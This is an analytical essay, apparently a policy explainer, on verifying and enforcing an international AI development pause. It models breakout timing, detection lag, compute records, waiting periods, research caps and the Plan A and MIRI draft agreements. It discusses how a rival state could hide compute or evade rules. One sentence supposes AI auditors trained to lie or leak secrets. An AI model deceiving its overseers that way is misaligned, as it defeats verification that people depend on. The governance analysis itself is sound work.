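| Change from the main example | Last month of cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| One-month response delay | 14.8 |
| Two-month response delay | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
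| Full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months | 19.1 |

Month 31.8 is as far as the calculation goes, because after that the scheduled end of the pause comes before B could catch up.

Every month of response delay shortens the agreement by about four months, so even an 11-day delay, like OpenAI's in September, would shorten it by about a month and a half. The length of a full-speed takeoff barely matters, mainly because Gan varies it while holding B's initial lag and catch-up time fixed. The result therefore doesn't show how much a faster takeoff would matter if it also let B catch up sooner.

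Closer rivals have a much harder time. In the main example, B's own research is so weak that A could match it with 1.7% of its computing power. In the next table, B is still six months behind but depends less on A's ideas.

| B's own research, as a share of A's computing power | Progress from diffusion at the start | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Last month of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
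| 1.7% | 81% | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| About 7% | 61% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| About 18% | 41% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 50% | None | 6.0 | Never starts |
| 100% | None | 4.4 | Never starts |

A rival that can do serious research of its own doesn't slow down as it approaches A, and it gets the full benefit of its new chips. If B has as much computing power as A, deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Halving the cost of monitoring would shorten the critical window to 3.45 months, which would let that agreement start. Otherwise, A would need a lead of at least 11.6 months.

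The 1.7% figure is doubtful because it depends on the two borrowed estimates and on how the model divides progress between research and diffusion. A country that can build frontier models probably has more research capacity than that. If so, month 18.9 is too late an estimate, and the second or third row of the table may be a better guide.

If A and B are equally capable, B pulls ahead on the first day of a breakout, so Gan instead measures a decisive lead by how much progress a country would make in the opening months of a full-speed takeoff. If six months of that progress is decisive, two equal countries can never sustain an agreement. If a decisive lead takes 12 months of progress, they can cooperate until month 12.4, and if it takes all 18, until month 22.8.

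How long the agreement lasts also depends on how a race would divide control between the rivals. If A would get 55% instead of half, B gains less from cooperating, and the agreement lasts only until month 10.8. If A would get 60%, it lasts until month 2.9. If B would get 55%, it lasts until month 25.7.

A could also break out. The main example gives B a constant 12 months to respond, but A's new chips would help a secret programme just as B's would. If A needs 12 months' worth of full-speed progress to gain a decisive lead, B's window shrinks faster than A's, and cooperation ends in month 12.4.

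### Matching each other's safety research

The countries can also prolong the agreement by making it more valuable. In the main example, B learns about safety half as fast as A. Gan considers an agreement that also commits B to match A's safety research, with inspectors verifying compliance. Over a 36-month pause, this cuts the simulated chance of catastrophe from 2.3% to 1.6%.

Applying the same proportional cut to the 10% risk in the payoff table reduces it to 6.8%, which raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. B then has less reason to cheat, and both countries are willing to pay more for monitoring, so the critical window falls to 5.44 months and cooperation lasts until month 25.5. Checking the safety research will cost something, but the agreement still lasts longer than before if the unit cost of monitoring rises by less than 27%.

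This works only if safety research doesn't make B's models more capable. That is an assumption of the model, but the AI Futures Project thinks most research will probably mix safety and capabilities, and that a regulator would find them very hard to tell apart. It suggests requiring American companies to publish the code and results of their safety work by default. A company that used this work to advance its models would then pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

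Publication would work less well during a pause. If A published safety research that contained ideas for improving models, B could use those ideas in a secret programme. Keeping the research private would protect the ideas but make it harder for inspectors to show that the work was safety research.

### When restarting is an empty threat

Deterrence also depends on B believing that A will restart. Once B is ahead or about to be, A has to choose between racing for half of the control and letting B have all of it. In the main example, A's payoff is 1.0 if it restarts and 0.6 if it waits, so it restarts. Compared with waiting, A gains 1.2 in expected control and loses 0.8 through development costs and the higher risk of catastrophe.

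If everything else stays the same, this choice reverses once the chance of catastrophe in a race exceeds 53%, and A is better off waiting. In Gan's own simulation, that chance is 80% at the start of the pause. At that level, racing gains A only 0.4 in expected control, which is less than the extra development cost alone (0.6). B can work out that A will do nothing even with perfect evidence, so no amount of monitoring deters B.

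Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly. With the simulated risks instead of the illustrative ones, A's threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months, and the countries can cooperate from then until month 10.4. For the first six months, something else would have to hold B back.

The problem remains even if takeoff is less dangerous. Suppose a single country's full-speed takeoff carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%. A race between the two countries then carries a 28% chance, and A would be willing to restart from the first day. But the countries also have less to gain from avoiding a race, so cooperation lasts only until month 0.1, or about three days, at the original cost of monitoring, and until month 5.3 at half that cost.

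A could make its threat more believable by arranging to restart automatically, but a false alarm would then start the race A considers too dangerous to join. The model leaves out milder responses, such as A disabling B's data centres or persuading B to stop. Either could be credible when a restart isn't, because neither requires A to race.

### How much weight the date can bear

Gan doesn't present month 18.9 as a forecast. The values placed on survival and control aren't based on evidence, and the other payoffs and the cost of monitoring are also illustrative. Doubling the value of control from 4 to 8 raises what both countries gain from cooperating, but it makes a successful breakout even more attractive. Deterring B then requires a 50% chance of detection, and cooperation ends around month 11.

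The inspectors in the model also never make a mistake, and everyone accepts their findings immediately. If false alarms instead have a 20% chance of ending the agreement and starting a race, whether or not anyone cheats, complying and cheating become less rewarding in the same proportion, so deterrence takes as much monitoring as before. But each country now expects to gain only 1.2 from the agreement and won't pay for as much monitoring. The critical window rises to 8.6 months, and cooperation ends around month 12. With the single-alarm trigger described earlier, two honest countries would have a 29% chance of getting through a year, and on the same reasoning the agreement could never start.

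The model's most doubtful assumption is that a breakout is decisive once B overtakes A's frozen frontier. If B cheats from the first day and A waits out the full 36 months, A still completes its takeoff first, in month 39.6, because B loses the benefit of diffusion when it passes A and its own research runs at only 13% of A's pace. B's breakout would therefore fail if only finishing first counted.

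Overtaking is decisive only if B can do something irreversible with a temporary lead, such as exploiting a weakness in A's networks. If B had to build weapons first, A could restart late and still recover, and the window would be much longer than 12 months. The assumption that overtaking is decisive is more plausible for a rival with strong research of its own, because that rival wouldn't slow down as much after passing A.

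A's window shrinks because B's computing power keeps growing. If both countries stopped adding chips, the window would stop shrinking. The model assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which is fast. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's stock of computing power was growing about 2.2-fold a year, or doubling every ten and a half months. At that rate, B's research capacity would take 21 months to double instead of 12, and A's window would close more slowly. The model also leaves out any effect of a pause on investment in chips, which might fall, or might rise if companies found more customers for their existing AI models.

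Stopping chip growth wouldn't necessarily keep the response window open, though. The AI Futures Project warns that even if companies had to devote all their computing power to customers, people could keep making models more efficient to run, and companies might stockpile training data for later. A secret programme could use both to get more out of the same number of chips.

A longer initial window would leave more room for these errors. The September 2026 forum post *AI breakout time* proposes setting the capability limit for a pause so that a breakout would take two to three years, partly because the estimate might be badly wrong. Breakout here means a rogue developer reaching gravely dangerous capabilities, not a follower overtaking a leader. If someone leaked a more efficient training method during the pause, the authority in charge could lower the limit and order the deletion of previously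 legal models. According to the post, GPT-6 is probably already too capable to keep under such a rule.

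## What could shorten the lag or lengthen the window?

Lowering the capability limit lengthens the breakout time, because a violator then starts further from a breakout. Waiting periods, caps on research computing and limits on chips also aim to lengthen it. Evaluators, computing records and early triggers instead shorten the detection lag.

Suppose B works at three times the ordinary pace while A is paused, and A can restart two weeks after it accepts the evidence. B gains six months of ordinary progress in two months, so A has about 45 days to detect the breakout.

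### Evaluators who stay

Even counting only from the day its team arrived at Anthropic, METR took 85 days to publish its review, nearly twice as long as A can wait. A permanent evaluator could work faster, because it would already know what normal work at B looks like and would only have to look for changes.

In September, Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sit among a bank's staff, and wanted them to examine a company's training process as well as its finished models. In November, Amodei called for a law requiring every frontier company to admit these evaluators, which matters because a company planning a breakout is unlikely to volunteer.

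Evaluators' salaries are cheap, since METR's team at Anthropic amounted to about two and a half people. The larger obstacle is that a company has to let outsiders see its secrets. Evaluators also can't watch a site they don't know about, and those who spend years inside a company may start to see things as its managers do. Replacing them regularly would help, but each new team would have to learn what normal activity there looks like.

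### Continuous records of computing use

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes records that evaluators could check. A company would log every job on its chips, including who started it, when it ran, and which model or data it used. People and AI classifiers would separate research that improves capabilities from everything else. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capability research, and an independent auditor would verify them. In the paper's example, a company that isn't holding back uses 64% of its computing power for capability research and 19% for customers.

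If the audit takes a week, it would detect a breakout between one and three weeks after it starts, depending on when in the two-week period the breakout began. That is well within A's 45 days, provided the records are complete.

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version would withstand a company determined to cheat. With extra measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing power, a company with a million H100s could still hide the work of 60,000. Executives could lie, staff could conspire without the executives' knowledge, and many projects are hard to classify. Dean and Larsen therefore want false disclosures to carry legal liability, as false financial statements do.

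*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that waiting periods and approval rules for training also need these records. Without them, a company could follow almost any restriction on the chips its auditors can see and break it on the others.

Rival states would need a method that depends less on the operator's honesty. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests tapping the fibre-optic links between groups of chips and sampling them at random, which is cheaper than recording all the traffic. If inspectors check a random 1% of the links every hour, and a secret job uses one link continuously, the inspectors have an 82% chance of sampling that link within a week. They would still have to recognise the secret job from the traffic they sampled. The design is also only a working draft.

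### Triggers set on early signs

Many safety rules apply once a company has a finished model to test or release. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than expected. Waiting for a dangerous model also ignores the research behind it, which somebody could steal before the company builds the model.

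A conditional commitment can take effect months earlier if its trigger is computing power rather than a finished model. If B moves chips from customers to research on 1 March and finishes a model on 1 June, a trigger based on computing power could fire in March, while one based on the finished model couldn't fire before June. The law that Amodei proposes would require a risk assessment each time a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally. For Claude Mythos Preview, the assessment for internal use would have come six weeks before the public announcement, but rivals would benefit only if someone told them about it.

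Computing power spent on research is a sensible thing to watch because more of it speeds up research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45.

Doubling research computing alone raises the pace by 37%. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for this lowers AI's own share of Anthropic's acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half.

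The equation also shows how such a trigger could fail. If a better model multiplies B's effective labour, B speeds up without moving any chips. A second trigger, based on how much of the research AI does without people, might catch this, but A and B could argue for a long time about what counts. A shift in computing power can also have an innocent cause, such as a large safety project. An early trigger is therefore better suited to starting an inspection than to ending the agreement.

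### What evaluators may tell rivals

More inspection isn't always better for an agreement. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) argues that monitoring must reveal enough to prove a state's compliance, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. Often no level of access meets both conditions, so states keep arming even when a deal would leave them better off. The paper finds this trade-off in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, the great-power arms competition between the world wars, and the Cold War.

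Suppose A needs at least x hours of access a week to detect a breakout, and B can safely allow at most y. A deal is possible only if x is no larger than y. In AI, y may be very small, because one document can contain a training method worth months of progress, and a complete list of B's data centres would show an attacker where to strike. The redactions in METR's report on Anthropic show that the problem arises even between a company and evaluators it invited in.

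One way to reduce x is to verify narrow claims. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* gives the example of proving that certain chips only run finished models and don't train new ones. B could prove this without showing A the models. But the finished models could still be artificial researchers, so A would also need proof of what the models were working on, which is much closer to B's secrets.

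The evaluators' messages could also be narrow. Every Friday, for example, the evaluators inside B could tell A that B has kept the commitment, that B has broken it, or that they couldn't confirm either. None of these messages would reveal how B does its research. Because they come on a fixed schedule, A would also notice if one were censored, and a missing message would be grounds for an inspection. But A would know almost nothing about how serious a breach was, so it would need a second, more detailed report before choosing a drastic response.

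B could protect the supporting evidence by sending A a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's computing log. This is a short code that doesn't reveal the log but no longer matches if anyone changes the log. In a dispute, a neutral panel could check the original log against the code. That would prove B hadn't edited the log after sending the code, but not that the log was accurate when B wrote it.

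AI auditors might raise y. The AI Futures Project points out that people can shut down an AI auditor and wipe its memory, so it could read everything B has and report its verdict without taking any secrets away. A and B would first have to agree on which model to use, and each would have reason to fear that the other had trained it to lie or leak secrets.

Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, see verification as a way to expand what the two countries can cooperate on. Coe and Vaynman's argument suggests that this expansion will depend more on how precisely inspectors' access can be limited than on how much they can see.

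### Waiting periods

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed federal legislation that included a speed limit on AI improving AI. At first, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic immediately adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and may lengthen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Anthropic also delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks.

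The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time each of these measures, and a cap on research computing, would gain. Lifland gives the first three estimates, which are medians of very uncertain forecasts.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks to fully automated AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months, respectively |
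| Six-week delay to one training run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 15% cap on research computing from January 2027 | About a year to the intelligence explosion |

Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That may be true of the commercial cost, but the effect on capabilities is much smaller because Anthropic's research continues and the delayed training run can use what the company learns in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model underestimates this delay, but only slightly.

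The estimates for the longer wait are also generous in assuming that the wait applies to every small improvement. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, finds Anthropic's offer hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from a point where Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. Six 14-day waits would delay that point by only 84 days, even if no progress happened during the waits. Häggström compares this to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing down from 90 km/h to 85.

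By the same arithmetic, waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to a delay of 12 to 18 months. Lifland's estimate of 3.5 to 5 months is much lower, though it measures the delay to a different milestone. Research continues on older models during a wait, so adding up the waits overstates the total delay. If anything, then, Häggström's criticism of the 14-day wait overestimates how much delay it would produce. He also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors have to do the same. In his view, a company that may be on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do.

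If B complies, a waiting period also lets evaluators test a new model before it speeds up B's research, so they can warn A before an acceleration begins. The delay estimates leave out this benefit. The AI Futures Project suggests a much longer wait of perhaps nine months, long enough that a model would probably reach the public before it helped build its successor. Outsiders could then measure the model themselves.

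The wait forces B's researchers to work with an inferior tool. Enforcing it also requires someone to decide whether a given task counts as AI research. Lifland mentions that a company could also get around the wait by using a competitor's released model for the research its own new model isn't allowed to do.

Breaking the rule takes no new chips or buildings, because B already has the model it is forbidden to use. Suppose using it would raise B's pace from 2 to 3. Ignoring a 14-day wait would then gain B about two weeks of ordinary progress over a rival that waits. Ignoring a 90-day wait would gain three months, so doing so with two successive models would give B the six-month lead assumed to be decisive. A longer wait slows honest companies more and gives a cheat more to gain, but it also leaves more time for detection. A 14-day wait could end before the next computing disclosure, since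 these appear every two weeks.

### Caps on research computing

A cap limits the share of computing power that a company may spend on capability research, leaving the rest for serving customers or safety research. The blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates a one-year delay, assuming a cap of 15%.

By a rough estimate from Tadepalli's equation, cutting research from 64% of a company's computing to 15% would slow software progress to 52% of its previous pace if labour stays the same. If AI does all the labour, and the company has to cut the number of artificial researchers in proportion, the pace would fall to 23%. A company working at three times the ordinary pace would slow to between 0.7 and 1.6 times the ordinary pace.

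The AI Futures Project expects a fixed compute cap to slow research immediately, and a waiting period to do little at first but more once AI is good at research. Most of the delay from a cap comes at lower capability levels, when extra time is less valuable for safety. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates caps about equal to waiting periods or slightly better, and considers a combination of the two ideal.

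Customers get some of the computing power that research gives up, which offsets part of the lost revenue, but they wait longer for better models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking extra computing power for safety work from customers with taking it from capability research. Taking it from customers early in the takeoff cuts the simulated chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if takeoff is less dangerous. Also cutting capability research lowers the chance by no more than one further percentage point.

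A government worried only about accidents might therefore prefer to leave research alone. But in Gan's model, taking computing power from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, so it doesn't lengthen the breakout time.

### Limits on total chips

A limit on the total supply of chips would affect research, training and customers together. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that halving the growth rate of computing power would also halve the growth rate of AI time horizons. On METR's software tasks, the doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to 7.2. This assumes that better software can't sustain explosive progress without more chips. If it can, chip limits would slow progress least when breakout time is shortest.

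A chip limit is much harder for B to break than a research cap. B can break a cap in an afternoon by reassigning chips it already owns, but it can't use chips that nobody has made. The United Nations brief notes that computing resources are measurable and held by few companies, so governments would know whom to regulate. Stopping chip growth would also remove the main reason the response window shrinks in Gan's earlier model of a pause.

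Limiting total chips would have a much higher economic cost than capping research, because everyone who wanted more AI, including hospitals and shops, would have to share a fixed supply. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that restricting training leads to rapid progress later if someone suddenly lifts or evades the restriction and can then largely catch up. A research cap creates this risk because companies keep their chips. In Dean and Larsen's example, dropping a 15% cap would let a company quadruple its research computing at once. Lifting a limit on total chips would allow a smaller jump, unless companies had stockpiled chips or saved up ideas for cheaper training.

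### Whether a rule also slows a violator

A rule that A follows and B ignores slows only A, which can create a breakout that wasn't possible before. If both companies work at three times the ordinary pace, neither gains on the other. If A then accepts a 15% cap and B secretly doesn't, B gains 1.4 to 2.3 months of ordinary progress on A every month.

Good records change this by limiting B to the computing power it can hide. The table below applies Tadepalli's equation again, with a decisive lead of six months. The last column assumes that B can hide 6% of its total computing power, as in Dean and Larsen's estimate.

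| Rule | A's pace | Time to a decisive lead if B ignores the rule completely | Time to a decisive lead if B can hide only 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% cap | 0.7–1.6 | 2.6–4.2 months | 21–24 months |
| Pause | 0 | 2 months | 6–21 months |

Records therefore shorten the detection lag for any large breach and lengthen the breakout time for a small one. In the last column, the cap also does at least as well as the pause, because 6% of B's computing power makes more difference against a rival doing no research than against one already using 15%. These figures include only software progress and leave out any improvement in B's efficiency during the breakout, so the longest are probably too optimistic.

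When a country limits only its own companies, its foreign rival can ignore the limit openly. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the United States can accept this because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. If American companies could use at most 15% of their computing power for research, they would together have 1.35 units of research computing, where one unit is China's total. China would have 0.64 units if it used 64% of its computing power for research.

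Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while the United States can't. If three American companies divided their country's share equally, each would have 0.45 units of computing power, less than the pooled Chinese project. The American advantage would then depend on whether the companies are allowed to share their results. American domestic limits would still slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy.

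### Plan A and the MIRI draft

Two groups have each combined measures like these into a full international agreement. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A, a scenario in which the world delays superintelligence until 2040. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would stop progress towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely. They think this might take decades.

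| | Plan A | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | A temporary pause, then slower progress and controlled growth in computing power | No large training runs, and no research that advances towards superintelligence |
| Inspection | Declared data centres, verified use of chips, and public research | Monitored data centres, chip tracking, inspectors and national intelligence |
| Response | Each side can destroy the other's AI computing power | Sanctions and suppression of AI projects outside the agreement |

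Under Plan A, each country would first declare its computing infrastructure. According to *Executive summary*, a guide to the plan, the world would then pause new training runs, probably by verifying that chips run only existing models. Training would resume after long negotiations. *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* describes how governments would later auction permits for new computing capacity and give the proceeds to their citizens.

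The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24. The draft would also prohibit keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside a monitored facility.

These limits work much like the centrifuge limits in the Iran agreement. If an H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them would take two years to do a run of 10^24 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than three years on 1,000 hidden H100s. It would take 12 days on 100,000, but a site that large would be difficult to conceal.

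Small experiments are harder to stop. Researchers could use the same 16 chips to do 10^22 FLOP in a week without anyone's permission, and thousands of such experiments might produce a better training method. The draft therefore restricts the research itself, but inspectors would find it much harder to establish a breach of that restriction than the existence of a roomful of undeclared chips. The draft was also meant to stop AI before it could automate AI research, and it acknowledges that further advances could make the agreement less effective.

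The designs differ most over secrecy. Scher and colleagues accept, as a drawback of their design, that inspections may leak sensitive information. The AI Futures Project would have countries make all AI research public, so inspectors would have few research secrets to leak. Dozens of companies could then catch up with the frontier, and B could gain a lead only from discoveries it kept to itself. But a secret project could also use every published discovery.

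Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A's initial verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to inspection.

Scher and colleagues envisage sanctions for states that won't join, and expect a coalition led by the United States and China to be strong enough to suppress dangerous projects elsewhere. But those two countries would be the first members of the agreement's governing council. If one of them violated the agreement, the other could hardly expect the council to act and would have to respond on its own.

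The AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", an arrangement that lets each side destroy the other's AI chips. One reason is that a long slowdown leaves the world with huge numbers of chips, which could drive a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed. Destroying B's chips would slow B far more than sanctions could but, like any sabotage, would require reliable evidence.

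Neither agreement is close to happening. Plan A gives its own proposal, or something like it, a 5–20% chance. Scher and colleagues say the political will doesn't exist. They also estimate that if the US paused without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, half the AI Futures Project's figure.

In the November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed developers could build it safely. Calling a pause undesirable is hard to reconcile with Amodei's reported willingness to back a verifiable global freeze, unless one reads the freeze as a condition that Amodei doesn't expect anyone to meet.

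Much of the disagreement concerns how much time safety research needs. In September, Amodei thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well. A research cap might provide that much time without China's agreement. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows without a deal with China. Such a deal would have to keep passing the timing test throughout those years.
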